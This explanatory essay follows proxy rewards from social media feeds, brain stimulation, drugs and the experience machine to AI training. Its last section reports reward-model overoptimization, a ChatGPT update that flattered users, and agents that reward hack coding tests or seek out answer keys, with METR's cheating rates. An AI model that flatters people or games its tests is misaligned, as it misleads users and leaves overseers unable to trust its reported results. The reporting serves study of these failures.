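Studies like these ask one person to leave while everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked college students, with real money at stake, about both leaving alone and having everyone at their college leave. A 2023 version of the paper reported that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. They would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

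A student with the average answers would therefore lose the equivalent of $59 by quitting TikTok alone, but gain $28 if everyone on campus quit. She would miss the jokes and plans that everyone else shares only if she quit alone. The usual calculation leaves out the harm to people who don't use the apps, and it shows TikTok and Instagram benefiting these students. When Bursztyn and colleagues include that harm, both apps leave the students worse off.

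Use is "unwanted" here in a different sense, which is that a student would rather TikTok did not exist but wants to use it given that it does. She may have perfect self-control and use the app for exactly as long as she intends, so a time limit would not help her. College students probably feel this pressure more than most people, and nobody knows how far the finding holds for older people who use Facebook for practical tasks such as finding a plumber.

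### How far most people are from the extreme

More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of a little over two hours a day, according to figures that Allcott and colleagues cite. That is roughly a seventh of their waking hours, which is a lot for something that barely existed in 2003, but they still spend most of the day on other things.

Participants in the 2020 experiment varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked how much they would ideally use their phones, 42% wanted no change, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Most said their phones made their lives better, and 19% said worse.

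Young people use social media more than adults do. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported an average of 4.8 hours a day. They answered separately for each of seven apps, which may inflate the total, but even three-quarters of that would be far above the adult average.

As with pornography, the share of people with a social media problem depends mostly on how strictly researchers define one. Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled studies from 32 countries in 2021 and found rates of around 5% under the strictest definitions and 25% under the loosest. In 2022, the World Health Organization's European office surveyed nearly 280,000 schoolchildren aged 11, 13 and 15. It counted use as problematic if a child reported at least six of nine symptoms, such as neglecting other activities or failing to cut down. 11% of the children met that definition, up from 7% in 2018. The increase is worrying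 because both surveys used the same questions, so a looser definition can't explain it.

Under strict definitions, about 5 to 10% of users are in serious difficulty. Many more people, perhaps around half of adults, spend somewhat more time on these apps than they would like.

### Videos and companions made to order

A ranking system can only choose among posts that people have made, but software that generates video could in principle search for the new clip that would hold a particular viewer's attention longest. That would be much more like designing a superstimulus for each viewer, as experimenters did for gull chicks with a striped rod.

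In September 2025, Meta launched a feed of generated video called Vibes, and OpenAI launched another in an app called Sora. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would change or close Sora if most users did not feel, looking back over six months, that it had improved their lives. This is a much better target than viewing time, if a company sticks to it. Sora soon topped the American download chart, but by January 2026 its monthly downloads were falling by 45%, according to the research firm Appfigures. Generated video was evidently not irresistible, at least in its first few months. However, users chose what to generate, so Sora was not yet a test of video that software had optimized for each viewer.

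Companion chatbots already produce a different response for each person. They act as a friend or lover, are always available and require nothing in return. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% had tried one and 13% used one every day. About a third found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. But 80% of those who used companions spent more time with their friends than with the chatbot.

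OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3. Those who chatted longest tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have talked more. People who seek out a companion app may well use it for much longer than these participants used ChatGPT, which is a general assistant.

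Some companion apps push for longer conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular apps in 2025. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with something like guilt or a hint of a secret still to tell. In their experiments, such replies drew up to 14 times as many further messages as a plain goodbye, but they also made people more inclined to give up the app. A company that measured only messages would keep the guilt, while one that measured how many customers stayed for a year might drop it. (Training chatbots on users' approval can also make them flatter people.)

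Lawmakers and some companies have started to set limits. Since January 2026, a California law has required companion chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 after several families sued it over teenagers' suicides.

### Courts and regulators

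In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and to stop switching them back to its own ranking. In February 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes TikTok's screen-time tools as easy to dismiss. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

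The Commission made similar provisional findings about Instagram and Facebook in July. It asked Meta to turn off endless scrolling and autoplay by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis of the legal argument contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic.

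In November the European Commission challenged how TikTok ranks videos. It provisionally found that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, including videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In effect, it is asking the company to replace one proxy with another. Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken such action before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok says the findings are inaccurate, and it can still respond before the Commission decides.

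American cases have gone further, though they concern harm to children more than ranking. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands like it to reach trial. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

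In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by nearly every state. The California Attorney General said the settlement was subject to court approval. Meta would set daily time limits for teenagers and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., according to Orlando Weekly. Most terms would last ten years, but the time limits and night block would initially last five, CyberInsider reports.

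A verdict about one young woman and a settlement that avoided a verdict are weak evidence about the average user, but better evidence about the companies' incentives. Meta agreed to stricter time limits only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable ones. It will pay at least $12.1 billion, and the full amount only if they do. A platform that limits teenagers to an hour loses users to rivals that keep them for three. Yudkowsky made the same argument about game makers in 2007. The platform's position closely resembles that of the student who can't leave TikTok unless others leave too.

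### Is engagement a fair measure of value?

People usually spend more time on things they like, and Twitter readers slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking picked. Allcott and colleagues point out that a feature can raise use because people enjoy it or because it makes stopping difficult, and that usage figures look the same in both cases. They suggest asking whether users would keep the feature if they chose in advance. Someone might keep a tool that finds old school friends but switch off automatic playback, even if each adds ten minutes to her day.

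Companies themselves also have a reason to limit engagement, because users who feel worse after every visit may eventually leave. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reported that Facebook had cut time on the site by 50 million hours a day, or about 5%, partly by showing fewer viral videos. He said the change would make the business stronger in the long run.

This restraint is weakest where users don't leave. Some stay out of habit, and others because their friends are there. A few large networks have most of the audience, so unhappy users have few alternatives. In both the limits experiment and the students' answers, people kept using products they wanted less of, which gives the company no signal that anything is wrong.

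The changes at Facebook also show how hard it is to choose a better measure. The 2018 ranking gave more weight to comments and reshares, which the company hoped would reflect conversations between friends. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, Facebook's researchers found that the new ranking favoured outrage. Since 2017 the ranking had also counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Staff found that angry reactions were especially common on misinformation and abusive posts, and in 2020 the company cut their weight to zero. According to *The Washington Post*, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

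So for three years the angry face had made the feed worse without increasing how much people used it. The ranking software's score could not reveal this problem, because it counted angry faces as a success. Employees found the problem by looking at which posts the score was promoting, and they had the authority to change the score.

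## Drugs, brain stimulation and the experience machine: who takes the most direct reward?

Food, pornography and social media reach the brain through the senses, while drugs and implanted electrodes can act on its reward systems directly. *Wireheading*, a term from science fiction, means stimulating one's own reward signal without the things that normally cause it. If capable agents tend to push proxies to extremes, people should do so most readily with drugs and electrodes, which can provide the reward without food or company.

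### What the rats gave up

Olds and Milner discovered the rewarding effect of brain stimulation by accident at McGill University in Montreal, and reported it in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints Olds's own account. An electrode had missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the corner where it had received a mild current. The experimenters later deprived the rat of food for a day and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. They stimulated its brain when it was halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that spot and never went on to the food.

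Olds then let rats stimulate themselves by stepping on a pedal. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), the fastest rats pressed about 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified floor to reach another pedal, and they put up with far more pain for stimulation than hungry rats did for food.

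The result depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24. So even direct stimulation can satisfy an animal, at least in some parts of the brain.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats half an hour a day to press one lever for water or another for stimulation, and later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected both food and water, and all eight had electrodes in or near the medial forebrain bundle, a main pathway of the reward system. The other eight kept eating and drinking. When the researchers replayed the same stimulation without requiring the rats to press for it, the rats ate and drank normally. The rats that neglected food and water were therefore still hungry and thirsty, but preferred the stimulation.

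The short sessions matter, because a rat with only half an hour has little time to both eat and stimulate itself. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer let rats stimulate themselves around the clock for about three weeks, with food always available. The rats did so a great deal but ate enough to keep up their weight.

Rats don't always want the strongest current either. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered stimulation. One also raised the current slightly, and the other lowered it. The two rats whose records they plotted switched between the levers for hours and kept the current within a fairly narrow range, much as gull chicks preferred a rod of medium thickness.

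### Better cages and other rewards

Researchers have studied the effects of animals' housing more with drugs than with electrodes. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin through a tube into a vein. Within 30 days, 90% of the cocaine group and 36% of the heroin group had died. The rats had food and water, but each lived alone with little else to do.

Rats often behave differently when they have an attractive alternative. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which 94% of rats chose water sweetened with saccharin over cocaine. Since saccharin has no calories, these rats were choosing one artificial reward over another. *Preventing Substance Abuse in Adolescents* describes a later experiment in which rats chose the company of another rat over a drug more than 90% of the time, even after three weeks on methamphetamine.

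The most famous experiment of this kind is Rat Park, a large shared enclosure that the Canadian psychologist Bruce Alexander built in the late 1970s. Rats living there drank much less morphine than rats in solitary cages. A replication published in 1996 failed, and other results are mixed. *Sex Differences in Behavioral Dyscontrol* reports that rats raised with companions and toys took less amphetamine than isolated rats. But in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats preferred alcohol to company. *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Fentanyl-Seeking Behavior and Protects against Stress-Induced Reinstatement* found that rats in enriched cages readily learned to take fentanyl, a very strong opioid, although they later sought it less. Better housing seems to reduce rats' desire for many drugs without eliminating it.

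### People with electrodes

The human evidence comes from a few patients, most of them seriously ill. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in the 1950s. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963), he described two patients who could stimulate several parts of their own brains by pressing buttons. They sometimes pressed at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One kept pressing a button because it brought him frustratingly close to recalling a memory.

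Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a depressed 24-year-old whom Heath was also trying to "cure" of being gay. B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure and warmth. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge describes the effect as intense sexual arousal with a compulsion to masturbate. Berridge doubts that the electrodes gave B-19 much pleasure.

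The clearest case of harm is a 48-year-old American woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that she began to stimulate herself compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the paper's description of the erotic sensations, which she heightened with short bursts at full power. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. Like people who take GLP-1 drugs to eat less, she wanted help resisting one of her own desires.

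Another patient behaved more like the rats with two levers. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a German man with an electrode in a reward area. He grew happier as doctors raised the voltage, but at the highest setting he found the happiness overwhelming and became anxious. The next day he asked for a setting slightly higher than the moderate one they had chosen, and his neurologist refused.

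Surgeons have since put electrodes into the brains of more than 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. Very few reports of compulsive use have followed. This is only weak evidence that people would resist direct reward, since the electrodes usually target areas that control movement and doctors limit the settings patients can choose.

### Wanting without liking

Someone who presses a button 1,500 times may not be enjoying it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. They argue that only wanting depends on the brain chemical dopamine.

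Researchers used rats' facial reactions to judge whether they liked a taste. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, and gape at bitter tastes. After researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and drinking voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution entered their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, without any sign that they liked it more.

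Experiments on people support the same conclusion. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that dopamine surges after a dose of amphetamine predict how much people want more of the drug but are poor predictors of how much they like it. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were choosing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

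On this theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system of vulnerable people more sensitive, sometimes for years. A familiar street corner can then trigger an intense urge even if the drug has become less enjoyable. According to an older theory, addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is highly addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild.

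Electrodes may produce wanting more easily than liking. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes the wanting system as large and widely distributed, and liking as dependent on a smaller set of "hotspots".

If this is right, severe addiction is a poor example of maximizing pleasure. An addict may get little pleasure from the drug, and *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) points out that they may know they will lose their family and job if they take the next dose. Their behaviour is still extreme, which shows that a reward process can drive a person hard towards something they neither enjoy nor, on reflection, value.

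### How many users become dependent

Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler estimated rates of dependence from a survey of about 8,100 Americans aged 15 to 54. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a survey of about 43,000 adults to estimate users' lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

| Drug | Had tried it (1990–92 survey) | Users who had become dependent (1990–92 survey) | Users' lifetime chance of dependence (2001–02 survey) |
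|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 76% | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23% | No estimate |
| Cocaine | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 92% | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 46% | 9% | 9% |

The two figures for tobacco differ so much partly because the later survey counted only people who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes or used a similar amount of other tobacco. It also allowed for people who would become dependent later, and half of nicotine dependence begins more than 27 years after first use. But the lower figure may understate the risk. In 2018 Max Birge and colleagues pooled eight surveys and found that about 69% of people who had ever tried a cigarette went on to smoke daily, at least temporarily.

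For heroin, Robinson and Berridge give a more recent range of 25 to 40%. They add that fewer than 4% of people who receive opioids for pain develop a problem with them. Household surveys probably understate the risk from heroin because they miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead.

In a companion paper, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that 84% of people dependent on nicotine, and more than 90% of those dependent on alcohol, cannabis or cocaine, would eventually stop being dependent. Half of those dependent on cocaine would do so within about five years, compared with 26 years for nicotine.

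A drug that most users can use without compulsion may still ruin or end millions of lives. Drug overdoses killed about 105,000 Americans in 2023, about 79,000 in 2024 and, on provisional figures, around 73,000 in the year to August 2025. The World Health Organization attributes about 600,000 deaths worldwide in 2019 to illegal and other psychoactive drugs and 2.6 million to alcohol. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year.

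### Soldiers who came home

The best evidence that setting matters for people comes from the Vietnam War. Heroin was cheap there, and so pure that soldiers could smoke it. In 1971 the US Army began testing men's urine before they flew home and made those who failed stay for detoxification. The government then asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. Her team interviewed about 900 men who had left Vietnam in September 1971.

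About 34% of soldiers had tried heroin in Vietnam and 20% had become dependent on narcotics, mostly heroin and opium. In the first year after they returned, 10% used narcotics and only 1% were dependent. That means about 5% of the men who had been dependent in Vietnam relapsed into dependence that year. Within three years, 12% had relapsed, counting even brief relapses.

The men had left behind the war, their fellow users and the cheap supply, and returned to families and jobs in a country where heroin was expensive and illegal. Robins couldn't separate these influences. The men who sought treatment for heroin in America at that time were also a different group, often with longer histories of addiction and crime. Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues followed 581 men whom California had sent to compulsory treatment in the early 1960s and found that 284 had died by 1997.

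The Vietnam study gives some support to each side of the dispute about proxies. Around half of the soldiers who tried narcotics became dependent, though most were ordinary young men, so a direct reward can make a large share of people dependent in a bad enough setting. Most of those who became dependent also gave up the drugs when their lives offered something better. Even heroin's pull evidently has a limit for an agent with other things to care about, but that limit depends partly on the agent's surroundings.

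### The experience machine

Few people ever try heroin. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would refuse a direct reward before trying it. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, they could come out to choose their experiences for the next two.

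Nozick expected people to refuse to enter the experience machine. He thought they want to do things rather than just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality. If so, pleasant experience is only one of several things people value. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would.

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Muehlhauser, 2011) makes the offer more extreme. A machine would provide "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for an unusually long life, and scientists would launch it into deep space so that nobody could interrupt. Muehlhauser found that most people still say no.

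People may prefer whatever life they have now, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. He told American students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, and asked whether they would like to leave. Around two dozen students read each version.

| What the students learned about their real life | Wanted to stay in the machine |
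|---|---|
| It was unlike the life they knew, with no further details | 46% |
| They were a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Most people would have left the machine in every version if they cared only about being in contact with reality. A desire for pleasant experience alone doesn't easily explain why half turned down the life in Monaco, unless familiarity also counts. Familiarity can't be all that matters either, because 54% of those who knew nothing about their real life still chose it over the only life they had known.

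In further experiments, published in 2014, Dan Weijers gave people a version of Nozick's original offer, and 84% refused to connect. Some gave reasons that the story was supposed to rule out, such as that the machine might break down. Weijers then asked what a stranger should do if he had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. This meant that neither choice was the status quo and that people were less likely to be thinking about their own families. Their answers split 55% to 45%.

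So status quo bias and practical worries explain a good part of the refusals. People's answers also depend on how the reward is delivered. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported that 29% of people would connect to the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. Perhaps the tank and the wires put some people off more than the fact that the experiences aren't real.

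None of these people faced a real machine. One of Muehlhauser's readers considered people's stated choices nearly worthless. He pointed to *World of Warcraft*'s hold on its players and predicted that a cheap experience machine would empty the streets. This is hard to test, though Sora's falling downloads suggest that immersive novelty doesn't automatically keep its users. The prediction also doesn't account for the fact that about a quarter of heroin users, and most drinkers, face a similar choice every day and get different results.

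### Refusing what one would later want

Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about animal and machine minds, argues that people refuse the experience machine because they judge it by the values they hold before entering. Someone inside would believe that their family was happy and would have no complaints. But someone deciding whether to enter can see that their children would be left without a parent, and their present values are about their children rather than their own beliefs.

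Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, uses the same idea to explain why people usually don't wirehead. On his website, TurnTrout, he argues that people learn to care about particular things, such as their dogs. They can foresee that cocaine would make them care less about those things, so they avoid it even though they know it would be rewarding. Another of his essays illustrates his broader theory of values with a man who is kind to his wife except at one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house.

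On this account, it doesn't matter that the man would behave badly in some situations, as long as he can foresee them. The account also explains why people accept small artificial rewards. Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without enjoying it. Drinking diet cola doesn't put anything else people care about at risk, while using heroin endangers almost all of it.

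Refusal of this kind depends on foresight, which people who become dependent often lacked. The University of Michigan surveyed American high-school seniors about their smoking and followed up five to six years later. Of those who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day, about 60% had expected to quit, but only 30% had done so and 44% were smoking more. Most adult smokers had their first cigarette before they were 18. Turner recognises the problem in a footnote, where he advises keeping cocaine out of the crib until children can understand addiction.

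Adults also misjudge the danger of addiction, sometimes because others mislead them. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive the drug was. Knowing the danger does not always protect people either, since the woman with the thalamic electrode understood her problem well enough to ask her family for help.

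Some of what looks like individual foresight may come from evolution or culture. The reader who predicted deserted streets also suggested that brains evolved to discount imaginary pleasures, because ancestors who lost themselves in daydreams would have left fewer descendants. This is speculative, but a clearer example of inherited protection is a gene variant, carried by about a third of East Asians, that makes alcohol unpleasant. Carriers are much less likely to become dependent on alcohol, though biologists disagree about why the variant spread. Tomasik expects natural selection to weaken the appeal of any drug that is common for long enough. He also suggests that boredom evolved partly to stop animals from exploiting one source of reward until they die.

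Culture can change behavior faster than evolution can change brains. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General officially linked smoking to lung cancer, 42% of American adults smoked. By 2023 about 11% did. Human brains had barely changed, but people had seen relatives die, governments had raised taxes and banned advertisements, and smokers had to go outside. Teenagers who turn down cigarettes today are using knowledge that earlier smokers gained too late.

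These defences take time to build, so they are weakest against something new. Fentanyl spread through the American drug supply within a few years of 2013, and many of those it killed thought they were taking heroin or a prescription pill, so they had no chance to refuse it in advance.

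## AI systems trained on approximate targets: what they have done so far

People can sometimes foresee what a drug would do to them and refuse it, but a language model has little control over its own training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The behaviour of AI systems trained on imperfect scores is therefore more direct evidence about AI than how people respond to candy or heroin.

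Many companies train chatbots with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a response. To build one, a company shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt and records which they prefer. The network learns to give each response a number r, so that the chance of people preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one response scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This lets a company use far more ratings than it could collect from people. But the reward model is a proxy that learned from a limited number of comparisons and misjudges some responses.

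### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push this score very high. Buying enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized responses for a small model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

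They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

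R is the gain in the gold score over the original language model, in standard deviations. The distance d measures how far the responses have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is found by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each new response's new probability to its original one, then averaging over the new responses. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. All logarithms are natural.

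For best-of-n, which picks the best of n responses, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, where responses are 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start. Reaching it takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Losing the whole gain, at d = 5, would take around 200 billion, so a developer who picks the best of a few dozen would hardly notice the problem. In reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Each training step moves the model further from where it began, so a developer can pass the peak by leaving the training running.

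Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using only results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the fall in quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance. This is mild evidence against the idea that capability alone makes a proxy fail sooner, but the researchers tried only two sizes, and they thought models of the time were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

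Part of the shortfall comes from the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the highest-scoring responses favors those whose scores are too high by chance. If the errors are ordinary random noise, true quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even after the extra length stops helping. Gull chicks' preference for red rods has a similar origin, but the chicks pecked less when the rod became too thick, whereas the small reward models' scores kept rising.

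Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new ratings during training. If they divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, and α and β stay constant, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The gain cannot keep growing with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

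### How much pressure the data can support

The 2022 study found no clear rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality can be at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of quality among possible responses, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows (d² in the earlier curves), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the limit and may make the responses worse.

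The limit grows very slowly with data. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the best achievable quality closely followed the predicted square root of a logarithm. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

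Aouad and colleagues also describe related work in which quality shows the same rise and fall when developers train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They add that combining several reward models, or using cautious estimates of their scores, can reduce the damage.

These results help developers judge when to stop optimizing. The optimized system's score is still rising when quality starts to fall, so the curves give no reason to think it would stop by itself. Because an AI model supplied the "true" ratings, the studies also leave out the errors people make when they rate responses, and a mistake of that kind soon reached the public.

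### The flattering update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

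The update did well in the usual tests before launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was behaving slightly oddly, but the company launched it because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

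This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, but it fits the wider pattern. People tend to press thumbs-up for answers that please them in the moment, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The trial users' approval was too similar to the new training signal to reveal the problem. Facebook's ranking score had the same weakness when it counted angry-face reactions as a success, but Facebook took years to correct it, compared with days for OpenAI.

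A later side effect was harder to foresee. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so ChatGPT began to mention them. OpenAI trained newer models on some of those answers, and several versions mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often. Like ice cream, the goblins were an unexpected result of a simple reward. The habit was harmless, and ChatGPT continued to answer questions.

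### Agents that cheat on tests

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many learn from automatic scores. A coding agent, for instance, may get a reward when its program passes a set of tests. Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the test was meant to measure, has therefore become a practical problem.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried several versions of the instructions for a task on which a model often cheated. Rogero reproduces the results.

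| Instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

So asking the model to behave made little difference on this task. Newer models can also cheat often. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

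GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate for this model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

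How often models look up answers instead of working them out depends heavily on the task. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, at a standard set of software problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successes came from finding a known solution rather than working one out. On a web-research test with 1,266 questions, Anthropic documented only 18 attempts by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to recover the answer key, involving at most about 1.4% of the questions. Sixteen of those attempts failed.

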